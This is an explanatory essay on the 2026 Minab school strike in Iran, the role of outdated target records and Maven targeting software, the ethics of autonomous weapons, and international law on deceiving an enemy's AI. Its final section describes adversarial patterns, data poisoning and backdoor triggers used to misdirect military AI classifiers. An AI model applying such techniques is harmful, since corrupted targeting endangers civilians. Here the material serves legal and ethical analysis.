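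The death toll is still uncertain, partly because Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike and kept most foreign journalists out, and the explosions left many remains unrecognisable. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. That is the firmest minimum, and Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The Iranian authorities announced 168 deaths, but Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an earlier official breakdown of 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, which adds up to only 150. Iranian officials have also put the toll above 175, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand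 Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Outsiders can check some of this story using satellite images, videos and the school's own website, which show that the building was a school and that a precision strike destroyed it while other weapons were hitting the base. A preliminary military inquiry found in March that US forces were probably responsible, though President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. The accounts of the analyst's note, the database label, Maven's recommendation and the reviewers' confidence all come from anonymous officials.

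### Why more reviewers did not help

Each reviewer in such a chain has a different job. A lawyer considers whether the law allows an attack on a Guard naval facility, and it usually does. A commander considers whether destroying it would help the campaign. Someone estimating civilian harm looks at the neighbouring buildings, because the method is based on the target's existing label. They can all do their jobs well and still approve a strike on a school if each assumes that someone else has checked what the building is.

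Adding reviewers can catch far fewer errors when they all rely on the same record. Suppose four reviewers each catch 80 per cent of wrongly labelled targets. If their misses are independent, all four will miss an error only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all trust the same record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and nearly 20 per cent may get through.

A small amount of shared error can let many more wrong labels through. Suppose that one wrong label in ten depends on a shared record, so the four reviewers either all catch it or all miss it, and that they judge the other nine independently. About 2.1 per cent of wrong labels then get through, 13 times as many as with full independence. A fifth reviewer who used the same record would reduce this only to about 2.0 per cent. A fifth reviewer with a different source, such as a new satellite image, who also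 caught 80 per cent of the errors that reached them, would reduce it to 0.4 per cent.

These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the chance of catching an error like the one at Minab. A reviewer who checks a target file against the database will find that the two agree even when the database is wrong, so the catch rate for that kind of error is close to zero.

Albergotti similarly argued soon after the strike that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

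Palantir has since added a check of roughly this type. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now review the intelligence behind a target again, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The check has reportedly caught some anomalies. It could have caught the Minab error if it had access to the system that held the 2019 note, or to recent images, but not if it used only the main database. It could also make reviewers less careful, since some at Central Command already believed that Maven did this.

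### The cuts to civilian-harm teams

After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

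Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blame the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

The cuts also affected the list of places that US forces are not supposed to strike, such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped one office's work on updating the list.

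A full team would have had a better chance of spotting the school than another targeting officer, since looking for schools was part of its job. But ten people dividing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, with only days to review them. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he was working there, and the wrong label had stayed in place through the years when these teams were at full strength. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

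### Human error or the pace of the campaign

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was probably a human error common in war. A good deal of evidence supports this. People wrote the record, people failed to correct it, and the analyst's note went to the wrong place long before Maven became central to targeting. Armed forces also made such mistakes before they had this software, as in 1991, when the United States mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site.

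On the other reading, an AI-enabled campaign made an error like this likely. Suppose that one record in 500 is as badly out of date as the one for Minab, and that reviews never catch such errors. A force that strikes 100 targets then has an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrongly listed site. If it strikes 1,000, the chance is 86 per cent. Software that lets a force attack more places can therefore make a disaster more likely, even if no single review gets worse.

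Speed alone does not increase the number of schools hit. If the force had struck the same 1,000 targets over a month and spent the extra time rereading the same database, it would have hit just as many. A slower campaign would have been safer only if people had used the time to look at other evidence, or if fewer targets had seemed worth striking, and neither was certain in February 2026.

The two readings are mostly compatible. The record was wrong because of human and institutional failures. The administration then demanded an overwhelming first day, and Maven made it possible to prepare one in the time available. It is still disputed whether the software also made people less careful. The evidence that it did is the officials' statement that some staff relied on Maven too much. That statement should be treated with some caution, since military officials have reasons to blame a contractor's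 product, and Palantir, the contractor, has reasons to blame the data. The full report could help by showing which images the reviewers opened, how long they spent on the site and what their training had taught them about Maven.

### Whether the United States met its duty to verify

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the customary duty to do everything feasible to verify targets applied in this war. More checking was feasible here than may be possible for a commander under fire, because the target was a building and the United States chose when to attack. If comparing each record with a recent satellite image and searching the web took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The US military could have managed even five times that much work. On the public evidence, the United States almost certainly breached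 its duty to verify. As Amnesty International USA argued in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), this holds whether or not the Pentagon used AI.

The rule that protects schools in case of doubt was little help, because the reviewers apparently had no doubt. The base next door does not provide a defence either. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The base might justify strikes on the missiles, but planners who knew about the school would have had to count its pupils in the proportionality assessment, and could have attacked at night, when the classrooms were empty.

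In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", with a mental element of recklessness. The mission said US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, according to Bloomberg.

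Recklessness is harder to establish than a failure to verify, because it requires awareness of the risk. Bloomberg's sources describe reviewers who were confident in the label, and someone who is sure that a building is a naval facility is not knowingly risking a strike on a school. The mission's case is stronger against their superiors, if they knew that the no-strike list was out of date, cut the staff who maintained it and then ordered more than 1,000 strikes in a day. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, however, argues that the lack of precautions was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that the targeting staff intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. But even if the result was foreseeable, the staff may not have foreseen it.

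The United States has also taken a narrower view of war crimes. After one of its aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. A state can be responsible for failing to pass an analyst's note to the people who needed it, but convicting an individual would require proof of what that person knew.

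The outdated record may not fully explain the strike. According to The Straits Times, the UN mission says in its report that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account of the inquiry mentions only the outdated facility label. If planners were targeting a particular person, they also needed current evidence that he was there, and a look at the site that morning would probably have shown parents collecting their children.

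### The unpublished investigation

Members of Congress began asking for answers within two weeks. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would withhold 75 per cent of Hegseth's travel budget until it received the findings on Minab and on three strikes in Yemen, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). More than two dozen senators asked again in July, and over 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. Some Republicans also want the findings. Senator Mike Rounds told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

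Officials have said the report was nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

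The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon said the investigation was unfinished, and by early December 2026 the Pentagon had released nothing.

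## Moral arguments over leaving targeting decisions to machines

The errors behind the Minab strike were largely human, and some roboticists and philosophers see such errors as a reason to leave more targeting decisions to machines. Some of their opponents doubt that machines would do better, which is a question of evidence. Others think a machine should not decide whom to kill even if it never hit a civilian by mistake. Both sides are mostly arguing about autonomous weapons, but several of their arguments also apply to software that advises an officer, and some to software that attacks other machines.

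### The case that machines could obey the rules better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, only better than soldiers do. The argument runs like this:

- Soldiers often break the rules, largely because of fear, anger, revenge and stress.
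- Engineers can build machines that have no such emotions and no need to protect themselves.
- These machines could one day identify targets at least as well as soldiers can.
- Armed forces should fight in the way that harms the fewest civilians, if they can still accomplish their missions.
- So once such machines exist, refusing to use them would cost civilian lives.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army surgeon general on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by kicking someone or wrecking property without need. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely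 to mistreat noncombatants.

This evidence supports the argument best when it is applied to patrols and checkpoints, where frightened or angry soldiers meet civilians face to face. It is much less relevant to staff who compile a target list days ahead, and nobody has suggested that the reviewers at Minab were angry.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, accepted much of Arkin's case in a 2013 report. A soldier who meets an unknown person may shoot at once to survive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the person fired first. That would fit the rule on doubt well. But it works only if the army is willing to lose the robot, and a missile in flight cannot wait to see whether someone shoots at it.

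Arkin admits that engineers have not solved the problem of telling combatants from civilians, and the error rates reported for Maven suggest how hard it is. Even if they solved it, it might not follow that machines should make targeting decisions. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found a campaign group on military robots, gives two reasons in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Flying a drone from a distance already removes soldiers from danger and so from much of their fear. A machine that identifies targets better than people could also advise them instead of making the decision.

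Asaro's point about advice is strengthened by the fact that a person with only a veto can't add targets to the machine's list. If a machine acting alone would wrongly strike 20 civilians and a reviewer stops one of those strikes, 19 are struck. But the reviewer may also stop lawful strikes, or take so long that civilians walk into the area, and either could lead to deaths. Arkin's argument therefore supports letting a machine act alone mainly where waiting for a reviewer would do more harm than the review prevents.

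The comparison with soldiers also leaves out the orders soldiers receive. Arkin lists genocidal thinking, revenge and collective punishment among the reasons people kill civilians, and says such thinking is alien to AI. But these ideas often come from leaders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to act on them. A machine would carry out an unlawful policy as reliably as a lawful one, unless its makers had built in limits that a commander couldn't remove. Heyns adds in the United Nations report that some soldiers show more compassion than the rules require, something a machine built to meet only the minimum would not do.

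There is still reason to take Arkin seriously. In a later article, he denied favouring autonomous weapons as such, but called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons for developing these weapons, which any objection has to outweigh. If 100 civilians would die in a campaign where people chose the targets and 60 in one where machines did, anyone who insisted on human targeting would have to justify the 40 additional deaths.

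### Whether a person must decide on each killing

Heyns (2017) separates two questions about autonomous weapons: "can they do it" and "should they do it". Accuracy tests can answer only the first. The second applies even to attacks on enemy soldiers, whom the law lets an attacker kill.

Asaro argues that a killing is lawful only if somebody interprets the situation, applies the rules on distinction and proportionality, and considers the lives at stake. In his view, only people have the authority to do this, and they may delegate it only to other people who can answer for how they use it, which a machine cannot do. He therefore concludes that nobody may leave the decision to use lethal force to a machine, even one that measurably outperforms people. He compares this to a court, where an accurate program still could not replace the human beings who hear the case.

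Heyns also objects that whoever writes the program or switches on the weapon decides to kill in advance, based on hypothetical situations. He likens this to a mandatory death penalty, under which everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider whether a particular person should. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as violating the right to life. On this view, an autonomous weapon violates its victims' dignity because it treats them as instances of a category.

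One reply is that soldiers already kill people without knowing who they are. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the law permits the attack because the people there are combatants, not because of anything each of them has done. This weakens the comparison with the death penalty, since a court punishes people for their own acts, while a soldier may lawfully kill a conscript who has done nothing wrong.

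Philosophers have had trouble finding a moral difference between killing by autonomous weapons and killing by human combatants. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that using autonomous weapons fails to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even conveys disrespect. A response with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins likewise note that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

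Artillery is a more useful comparison than landmines. Both kill without a decision about each victim, but hardly anyone wants to ban artillery, while opponents of autonomous weapons can condemn landmines as well. Heyns counts the lack of such a decision among the reasons for banning mines.

Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not for every shot, so his view allows artillery and also some autonomous weapons. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in an empty valley for the next half hour has thought about that valley and those tanks, much as an artillery officer thinks about a trench. A commander who sends the same weapon over a whole province for a month has not thought about its targets in this way. On this version, the dignity objection limits how long and how widely a weapon may operate. Asaro wants an informed human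 decision about the lives at stake in "each and every use of force". That standard is clearer, but much ordinary shelling might fail it.

It is also unclear how much the dignity objection should weigh against saving lives. In the UN report, Heyns treats it as overriding, so no level of technical competence could justify using such weapons. That is hard to accept if 40 more civilians would die as a result, since they also have a claim to respect. Sharkey (2018) thinks opponents would be wise not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise it too.

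### Killing for the right reasons

A related objection concerns motives. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral reasoning can't be reduced to a code of rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. If killing is fully justified only when the killer acts for the reasons that justify it, then killing by a machine is not fully justified, even if the machine picks the right target. People who hold this view compare the machine to a soldier who obeys every rule but doesn't care why the rules exist, and most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers.

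The claim about rules is weaker than it was a decade ago, because developers can train language models on examples without writing down every moral rule. The strongest models' advice complied with IHL in most of the WARBENCH scenarios. That compliance doesn't show that the models had reasons of their own, so it doesn't affect the claim about motives.

The people who send an autonomous weapon can have reasons for killing, even if the weapon has none. If a commander sends it against a tank column because the column is shelling a town, the crews die for that reason. Nobody objects that a rifle bullet has no reasons, because the person who fired it has them. The objection works against autonomous weapons only if the machine makes a decision that replaces the commander's.

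*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the objection rests on an incoherent assumption. There is certainly a tension in treating the machine as enough of an agent to take the decision away from the commander, but not enough of one to have reasons or bear blame. Even if the objection succeeds, a large enough saving of civilian lives could outweigh it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding the prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI is in control.

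Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death. This is the least respect an attacker owes an enemy, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow then rules out each candidate:

- The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer about the risk, or if the system learned from experience and did something they could not have predicted.
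- The commander's orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

It would therefore be wrong to deploy the weapon. An army could insist on punishing the commander, but that would be unjust.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that an agent can be too independent for its commander to control and still not be responsible for what it does. A machine that could suffer could properly be punished, but it would also be a moral person, and sending it to war would be morally no better than sending a human soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building machines that respond to blame. That might improve their behaviour, but a bereaved family could reasonably doubt that anyone had answered for the death.

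Armed forces usually reply that the commander accepts the risk. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons but finds it odd for weapons meant to choose targets intelligently, because it treats their intelligence as just another source of inaccuracy.

The reply is better than Sparrow allows. To be responsible for what a machine does, a commander doesn't need to predict each act, only how often it goes wrong and in what conditions. If it attacks surrendering soldiers in one engagement out of ten, a commander who knows this can be held responsible for sending it. If it does so once in a million engagements, the attack is like an accident caused by a shell with a hidden defect, and Sparrow concedes that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame.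 His objection is to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. When nobody knows the failure rate, deploying the weapon without finding out is already wrong, and the person who ordered it is responsible for that.

The remaining gap is one of seriousness, because the commander answers for running a risk, perhaps a reckless one, but nobody answers for deliberately bombing prisoners. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance. A defence minister who signed one would have a strong motive to demand thorough tests, and could not later complain that being held responsible was an unfair surprise. But accepting responsibility for a wrong in advance does not make someone guilty of committing it.

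### When an officer approves the software's choice

Some critics of autonomous weapons extend their objections to decision-support systems, where a person formally makes the decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the question of who is responsible for the label remains, even though the pilot fired the missile. Asaro argues that having a person in the loop is necessary but not enough, because someone who presses a button for each name on a list may be no better than an automaton.

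How far the dignity objection applies therefore depends on how the officer reviews each target. If the officer has read the evidence on a particular man and could refuse the strike, a human being has considered whether to kill him. If the officer checked only that the target was male, as reportedly happened with Lavender, nobody seriously considered him as an individual. Heyns has no special objection to machines that remain under "meaningful human control", but requiring an officer's approval does not guarantee that control.

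The objection about motives suggests testing a decision by asking the officer why this man was a target. "He has carried ammunition to that position three times" is a reason for attacking him, while "The software gave him 83" is at most evidence that a reason exists. An officer who cannot say what the reason is has not done all the moral reasoning the decision requires. Much the same problem arises when an informant says "trust me", so it is not unique to software.

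The responsibility gap is smaller when an officer approves each strike than with autonomous weapons, because the officer could have refused. But Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment still applies. A force that gives an officer a queue of targets, with a summary and a few seconds for each, can later blame that officer for errors that only the developer or the data supplier could have found. Asaro argues that it is unethical to design a system this way. That seems right, and it means a fair inquiry would have to look at whoever set the pace of work as well as whoever approved the strike.

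### When the target is a machine

Asaro counts cyber attacks among the methods that could use lethal force without a human decision. But most attacks on computers are not lethal, and the argument from human dignity does not apply to a radar. If software disables a radar and nobody is hurt, it makes little moral difference whether a person or the program chose it. The responsibility gap also matters less, because there is no death for which someone should be held responsible.

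Arkin's argument is also strongest here, because bombing a radar may kill its crew and the people living nearby, while switching it off may kill no one. Asaro quotes a 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, a former president of the ICRC, who said that cyber operations might in certain cases cause less incidental civilian harm than conventional weapons. He added that the duty of precaution might then require a commander to consider cyber operations.

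The objections return when disabling or misdirecting a machine foreseeably kills people. Suppose a program shuts down the air-defence computer, which also tracks civilian flights, and two airliners collide. The program was not built to kill the passengers. Heyns contrasts a self-driving car, whose designers want it to avoid hitting people, with a weapon built to kill. A program that disables radars is closer to the car if its designers took real care over civilian flights. But somebody still had to weigh the danger to the passengers against the value of disabling the radar. If no one did so before releasing the program, the passengers died without anyone having considered them, which is what Asaro objects to.

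A program that redirects an enemy missile onto a barracks is much closer to a weapon, because it uses the missile to kill the people inside. The dignity objection applies to it about as strongly as to an autonomous weapon, and the enemy's ownership of the missile makes no moral difference. If the missile hits a block of flats instead, the side that launched it and the side that redirected it may both have contributed to the deaths, and the law has to divide the duties between them. Morally, the side that redirected the missile can't excuse itself because the other side launched it, at least if it could foresee where the missile might land.

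The responsibility gap could be wider for programs that attack enemy networks autonomously than for autonomous weapons. A commander can look at a valley before sending a weapon there, but may know very little about what depends on a computer in an enemy network. Whoever decides to release the program without that knowledge bears much of the blame, as they would for using an untested weapon.

### Moral blame, criminal guilt and the responsibility of states

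Sparrow's argument concerns moral and legal responsibility together, but automation does not affect all kinds of responsibility equally.

Moral blame depends on what people knew or should have known and what they could have done differently. Many people can share it, and one person's blame does not reduce another's. Automation makes blame harder to trace, and Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. Still, a careful inquiry can usually identify choices that somebody should have made differently, such as setting a threshold too low or skipping a test.

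Criminal guilt usually also requires a particular state of mind. A commander who sends a weapon to a town in order to kill civilians is as guilty as one who sends troops to do it. The case is harder when a commander knows that the weapon mistakes one bus in five for a troop carrier and recklessly sends it anyway, hoping it will hit no civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under the stricter statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who reasonably relied on sound tests would not be guilty under either standard.

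Automation weakens criminal liability most, because it can spread the relevant knowledge among people who never speak to each other. A developer may know that false positives double in crowded streets, and an intelligence officer may know that refugees have filled the town, while the commander knows neither. Together they knew enough to stop the attack, but none had a guilty mind. Prosecutors can't easily fill the gap with command responsibility, which makes commanders liable when they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine doesn't commit crimes, so there may be none for the commander to have prevented. The United Nations report also raises the question of whether commanders could understand the programming well enough to be liable.

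However, software can make some prosecutions easier. A log can show which warning appeared on the screen and who dismissed it, whereas nobody can replay what a soldier saw. A signed test report that states the error rate is good evidence that the signer knew the risk. The UN report suggests requiring armed forces to assign responsibility before they use such a weapon, record what it does and review the footage after every lethal use. These measures would help only if investigators outside the unit could see the records.

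Automation weakens state responsibility less than any other kind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. No court has to find an individual guilty first, so if the developer, the intelligence officer and the commander all serve the same state, that state can be responsible even though none of them knew everything. Victims would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, for instance because the force as a whole failed to take feasible precautions, and this can be very difficult if the state keeps its records secret. Even a state that paid in full would not meet Sparrow's demand for a person who can explain to a family why their relative died.

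## When deceiving or corrupting an enemy's AI counts as an attack

When one side redirects the other's missile into a block of flats, the legal question is which side had a duty to consider the risk to the residents beforehand. This is fairly simple to answer if a hacker took over the missile's controls, because the hacker then becomes the attacker. It is much harder if the side that interfered only tricked the software that picks the target.

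Suppose an autonomous drone is hunting a tank parked in an empty yard. The tank's crew hangs a patterned banner at the entrance to a market street 80 metres away. Shoppers take the banner for an awning, but the drone's software labels it a tank, with more confidence than it gives the real one, and the drone fires a missile into the street. The deployer launched the drone but expected no civilian deaths, while the crew fired nothing and wanted only to save the tank.

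The duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions fall mostly on whoever carries out an attack. A harmless-looking act with foreseeable violent effects can count as an attack, so hanging up a banner that deceives an enemy's AI could be one. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a method for deciding when it is, based mainly on what the interfering party knew and wanted.

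### Adversarial inputs, data poisoning and backdoors

In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that Google's image classifier associated with rifles. Anyone could see that it was a turtle, but the classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent confidence, even when the researchers rotated and flipped it. Some of the pixel patterns that a classifier associates with a label mean nothing to people. As Kwik puts it, a model might cope with the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker.

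The turtle and the banner are adversarial inputs. Using one requires no access to the enemy's system, because the interfering party changes only what the sensors pick up. In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in the picture on a roadside television screen, and passing Tesla cars switched on their windscreen wipers. The interfering party has control only while the pattern is in view, and often cannot find out which label the system assigned.

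Data poisoning happens earlier, while the system is still learning. Kwik compares it to secretly adding a line to a squad's training programme so that the soldiers always rush to the middle of a room with a red carpet. Their commander cannot discover the problem until they enter such a room. Similarly, a deployer could test a poisoned drone carefully, carry out the required legal review and still approve it in good faith. Poisoning requires some access, though leaving tampered pictures on the internet for a careless developer to collect is sometimes enough. The effect can last as long as the model, but the deployer decides when and where to use the weapon.

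A backdoor combines the two techniques. The interfering party poisons the model so that it works normally until a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment, researchers poisoned a program that reads handwritten digits so that it read any digit as "8" whenever a single pixel appeared in the corner of the picture. A backdoor gives the interfering party the most control, because that party chooses both the error and when it happens. If a fleet of drones runs on the same model, one trigger could affect all of them.

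### What the interfering party is trying to achieve

Kwik sorts these countermeasures by their military purpose. The table applies his five strategies to the banner. "Attacker's duties" means verifying the target, weighing civilian harm against military advantage and taking precautions.

| Aim | Version of the banner case | Attack by the interfering party? | Who has the attacker's duties for the result |
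|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system hit its own side | The crew puts the pattern beside the deployer's fuel trucks | Yes | Interfering party |
| Make it hit civilians | The crew wants the missile to kill shoppers | Yes, and always unlawful | Interfering party |
| Make it hit anything else | The crew wants the missile to go anywhere but the tank | Yes, if harm is foreseeable | Interfering party if harm is foreseeable, otherwise deployer |
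| Make it overlook real targets | A pattern on the tank hides it | Usually not | Deployer |
| Make it perform worse | The pattern lowers the drone's accuracy in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is | Depends on the same thing |

Turning a weapon on its owner's forces is a lawful aim, but the crew would have to plan it like any other attack, by confirming that the trucks were military, estimating how many civilians were nearby and, if feasible, waiting until there were fewer.

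Turning a weapon on civilians can also bring a military benefit. In a fictional example from Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), a vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines, and the occupier's automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of people carrying them. The occupier has to withdraw the guns amid public outrage, which is what its enemy wanted. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, that it broke the ban on making civilians the object of attack, and that it was possibly a war crime.

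The original banner belongs in the table's third row, since the crew gains just as much if the missile hits a tree as if it hits a bus. Similarly, in the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb residential neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to protect its military sites, not to have homes destroyed. In Kwik's view, this indifference does not matter legally. If the crew can foresee that the missile will kill or injure people or damage objects, it is carrying out an attack and must consider whether that attack is indiscriminate and reduce the risk to civilians as far as feasible.

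A pattern that hides the tank makes the drone less violent, so it is hard to call using the pattern an attack. Some lawyers would call it one if it seriously damaged the deployer's military capacity, just as disabling an air-defence system is an attack. That label would change little in practice, because hiding a tank adds hardly any danger to civilians. The case is different if the drone can't find the tank and targets something else.

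Making a system less accurate is the easiest strategy, and it may persuade the deployer to withdraw the system. Whether it counts as an attack depends on the circumstances. If a gun protects convoys from ambushes in a city, spoiling its accuracy there can be expected to cause civilian deaths. By contrast, the effects can be unpredictable when an intruder drone sends false messages to a swarm, an example Kwik describes in a Lieber Institute article. Small changes in such a swarm can have chaotic effects that neither side could predict, and Kwik admits that the method may then give no clear answer about who is responsible.

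The techniques also differ in how foreseeable their harm is. In one of Kwik's examples, a party poisons a weapon so that it opens fire more readily, but the deployer will not use it until next month, at a place the deployer chooses. Kwik thinks the harm is then too abstract to make the poisoning an attack, since nobody could estimate civilian deaths in an unknown place. A backdoor is the most likely of the three techniques to count as an attack, because the party that triggers it can usually see where the weapon is.

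### Harm that the crew foresees but does not want

Lawyers mostly agree that a crew is attacking if it hangs the banner to kill shoppers in enemy territory, and that it is not if it could not have known about the market. They disagree about a crew that knows the market is open and wants only to save its tank.

Suppose the banner draws the missile eight times out of ten, and a hit would kill ten people at noon or one at dawn. The crew's decision then leads to 8 expected deaths at noon or 0.8 at dawn. The deployer expects none, because it assumes that the missile will hit a tank in an empty yard. Unless the crew counts as an attacker, nobody has to weigh the eight expected deaths at noon against the value of the tank.

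The most relevant rule is Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 expert text that does not bind states. The rule makes a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" responsible for its later use, according to the degree and duration of that control. The commentary also covers people who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. As Kwik reads the commentary, they become responsible if they knowingly or intentionally make the weapon strike a target or type of target of their choice, or if they intend it to strike civilians or to fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee that its fire will become indiscriminate, they probably breach the duty of constant care and the duty to protect their own civilians, but they do not become the attacker.

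William Boothby, a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, reached a similar position by comparing the defense to a fencer's parry. The defending crew turns the missile away from its target without choosing a new one. On this view, the crew is not an attacker because it is not using the missile as its own weapon. The deployer remains responsible for where the missile lands, just as it would if the missile had missed in fog.

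Kwik agrees with Boothby when the consequences are too uncertain to foresee, but his test depends mainly on what the defender knows rather than what the defender wants, which is Boothby's test. Kwik also disagrees with the *Oslo Manual*. He thinks an interfering party that foresees indiscriminate fire should count as an attacker, because even a careful deployer may be unable to detect an adversarial input before it takes effect. If the crew has no duty to protect the shoppers from the banner, and the deployer cannot protect them, the shoppers lose most of the law's protection.

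The wording of the *Oslo Manual* leaves it unclear how far it conflicts with Kwik's view. The paragraph on foreseeable effects applies "in the circumstances described in" the previous paragraph, which covers people who intend to harm civilians or cause indiscriminate attacks. It may therefore only add breaches for people who already have that intention, and not apply to a crew that foresees the harm without wanting it.

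It is also unclear whether hanging the banner counts as a parry. Jamming may send a missile in any direction, but a banner stays where the crew hung it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the crew knowingly chose the market entrance as the new target, which would make it responsible under the *Oslo Manual* as well. Boothby leaves such cases open in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that a defender becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against the side that fired it. He finds it difficult to call deflection an attack if the defender does not direct the weapon at anything else, and he expects the many cases in between to be hard to classify.

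Kwik's approach protects civilians better, but it creates a problem for ordinary decoys. An inflatable tank outside a village also draws fire, and a good one can fool a careful gunner as completely as the banner fools the drone. If every use of a decoy that foreseeably attracts a missile counts as an attack on the place where the missile lands, many traditional ruses look unlawful, because attackers may strike only military objectives and the law defines everything else, even an empty car park, as a civilian object.

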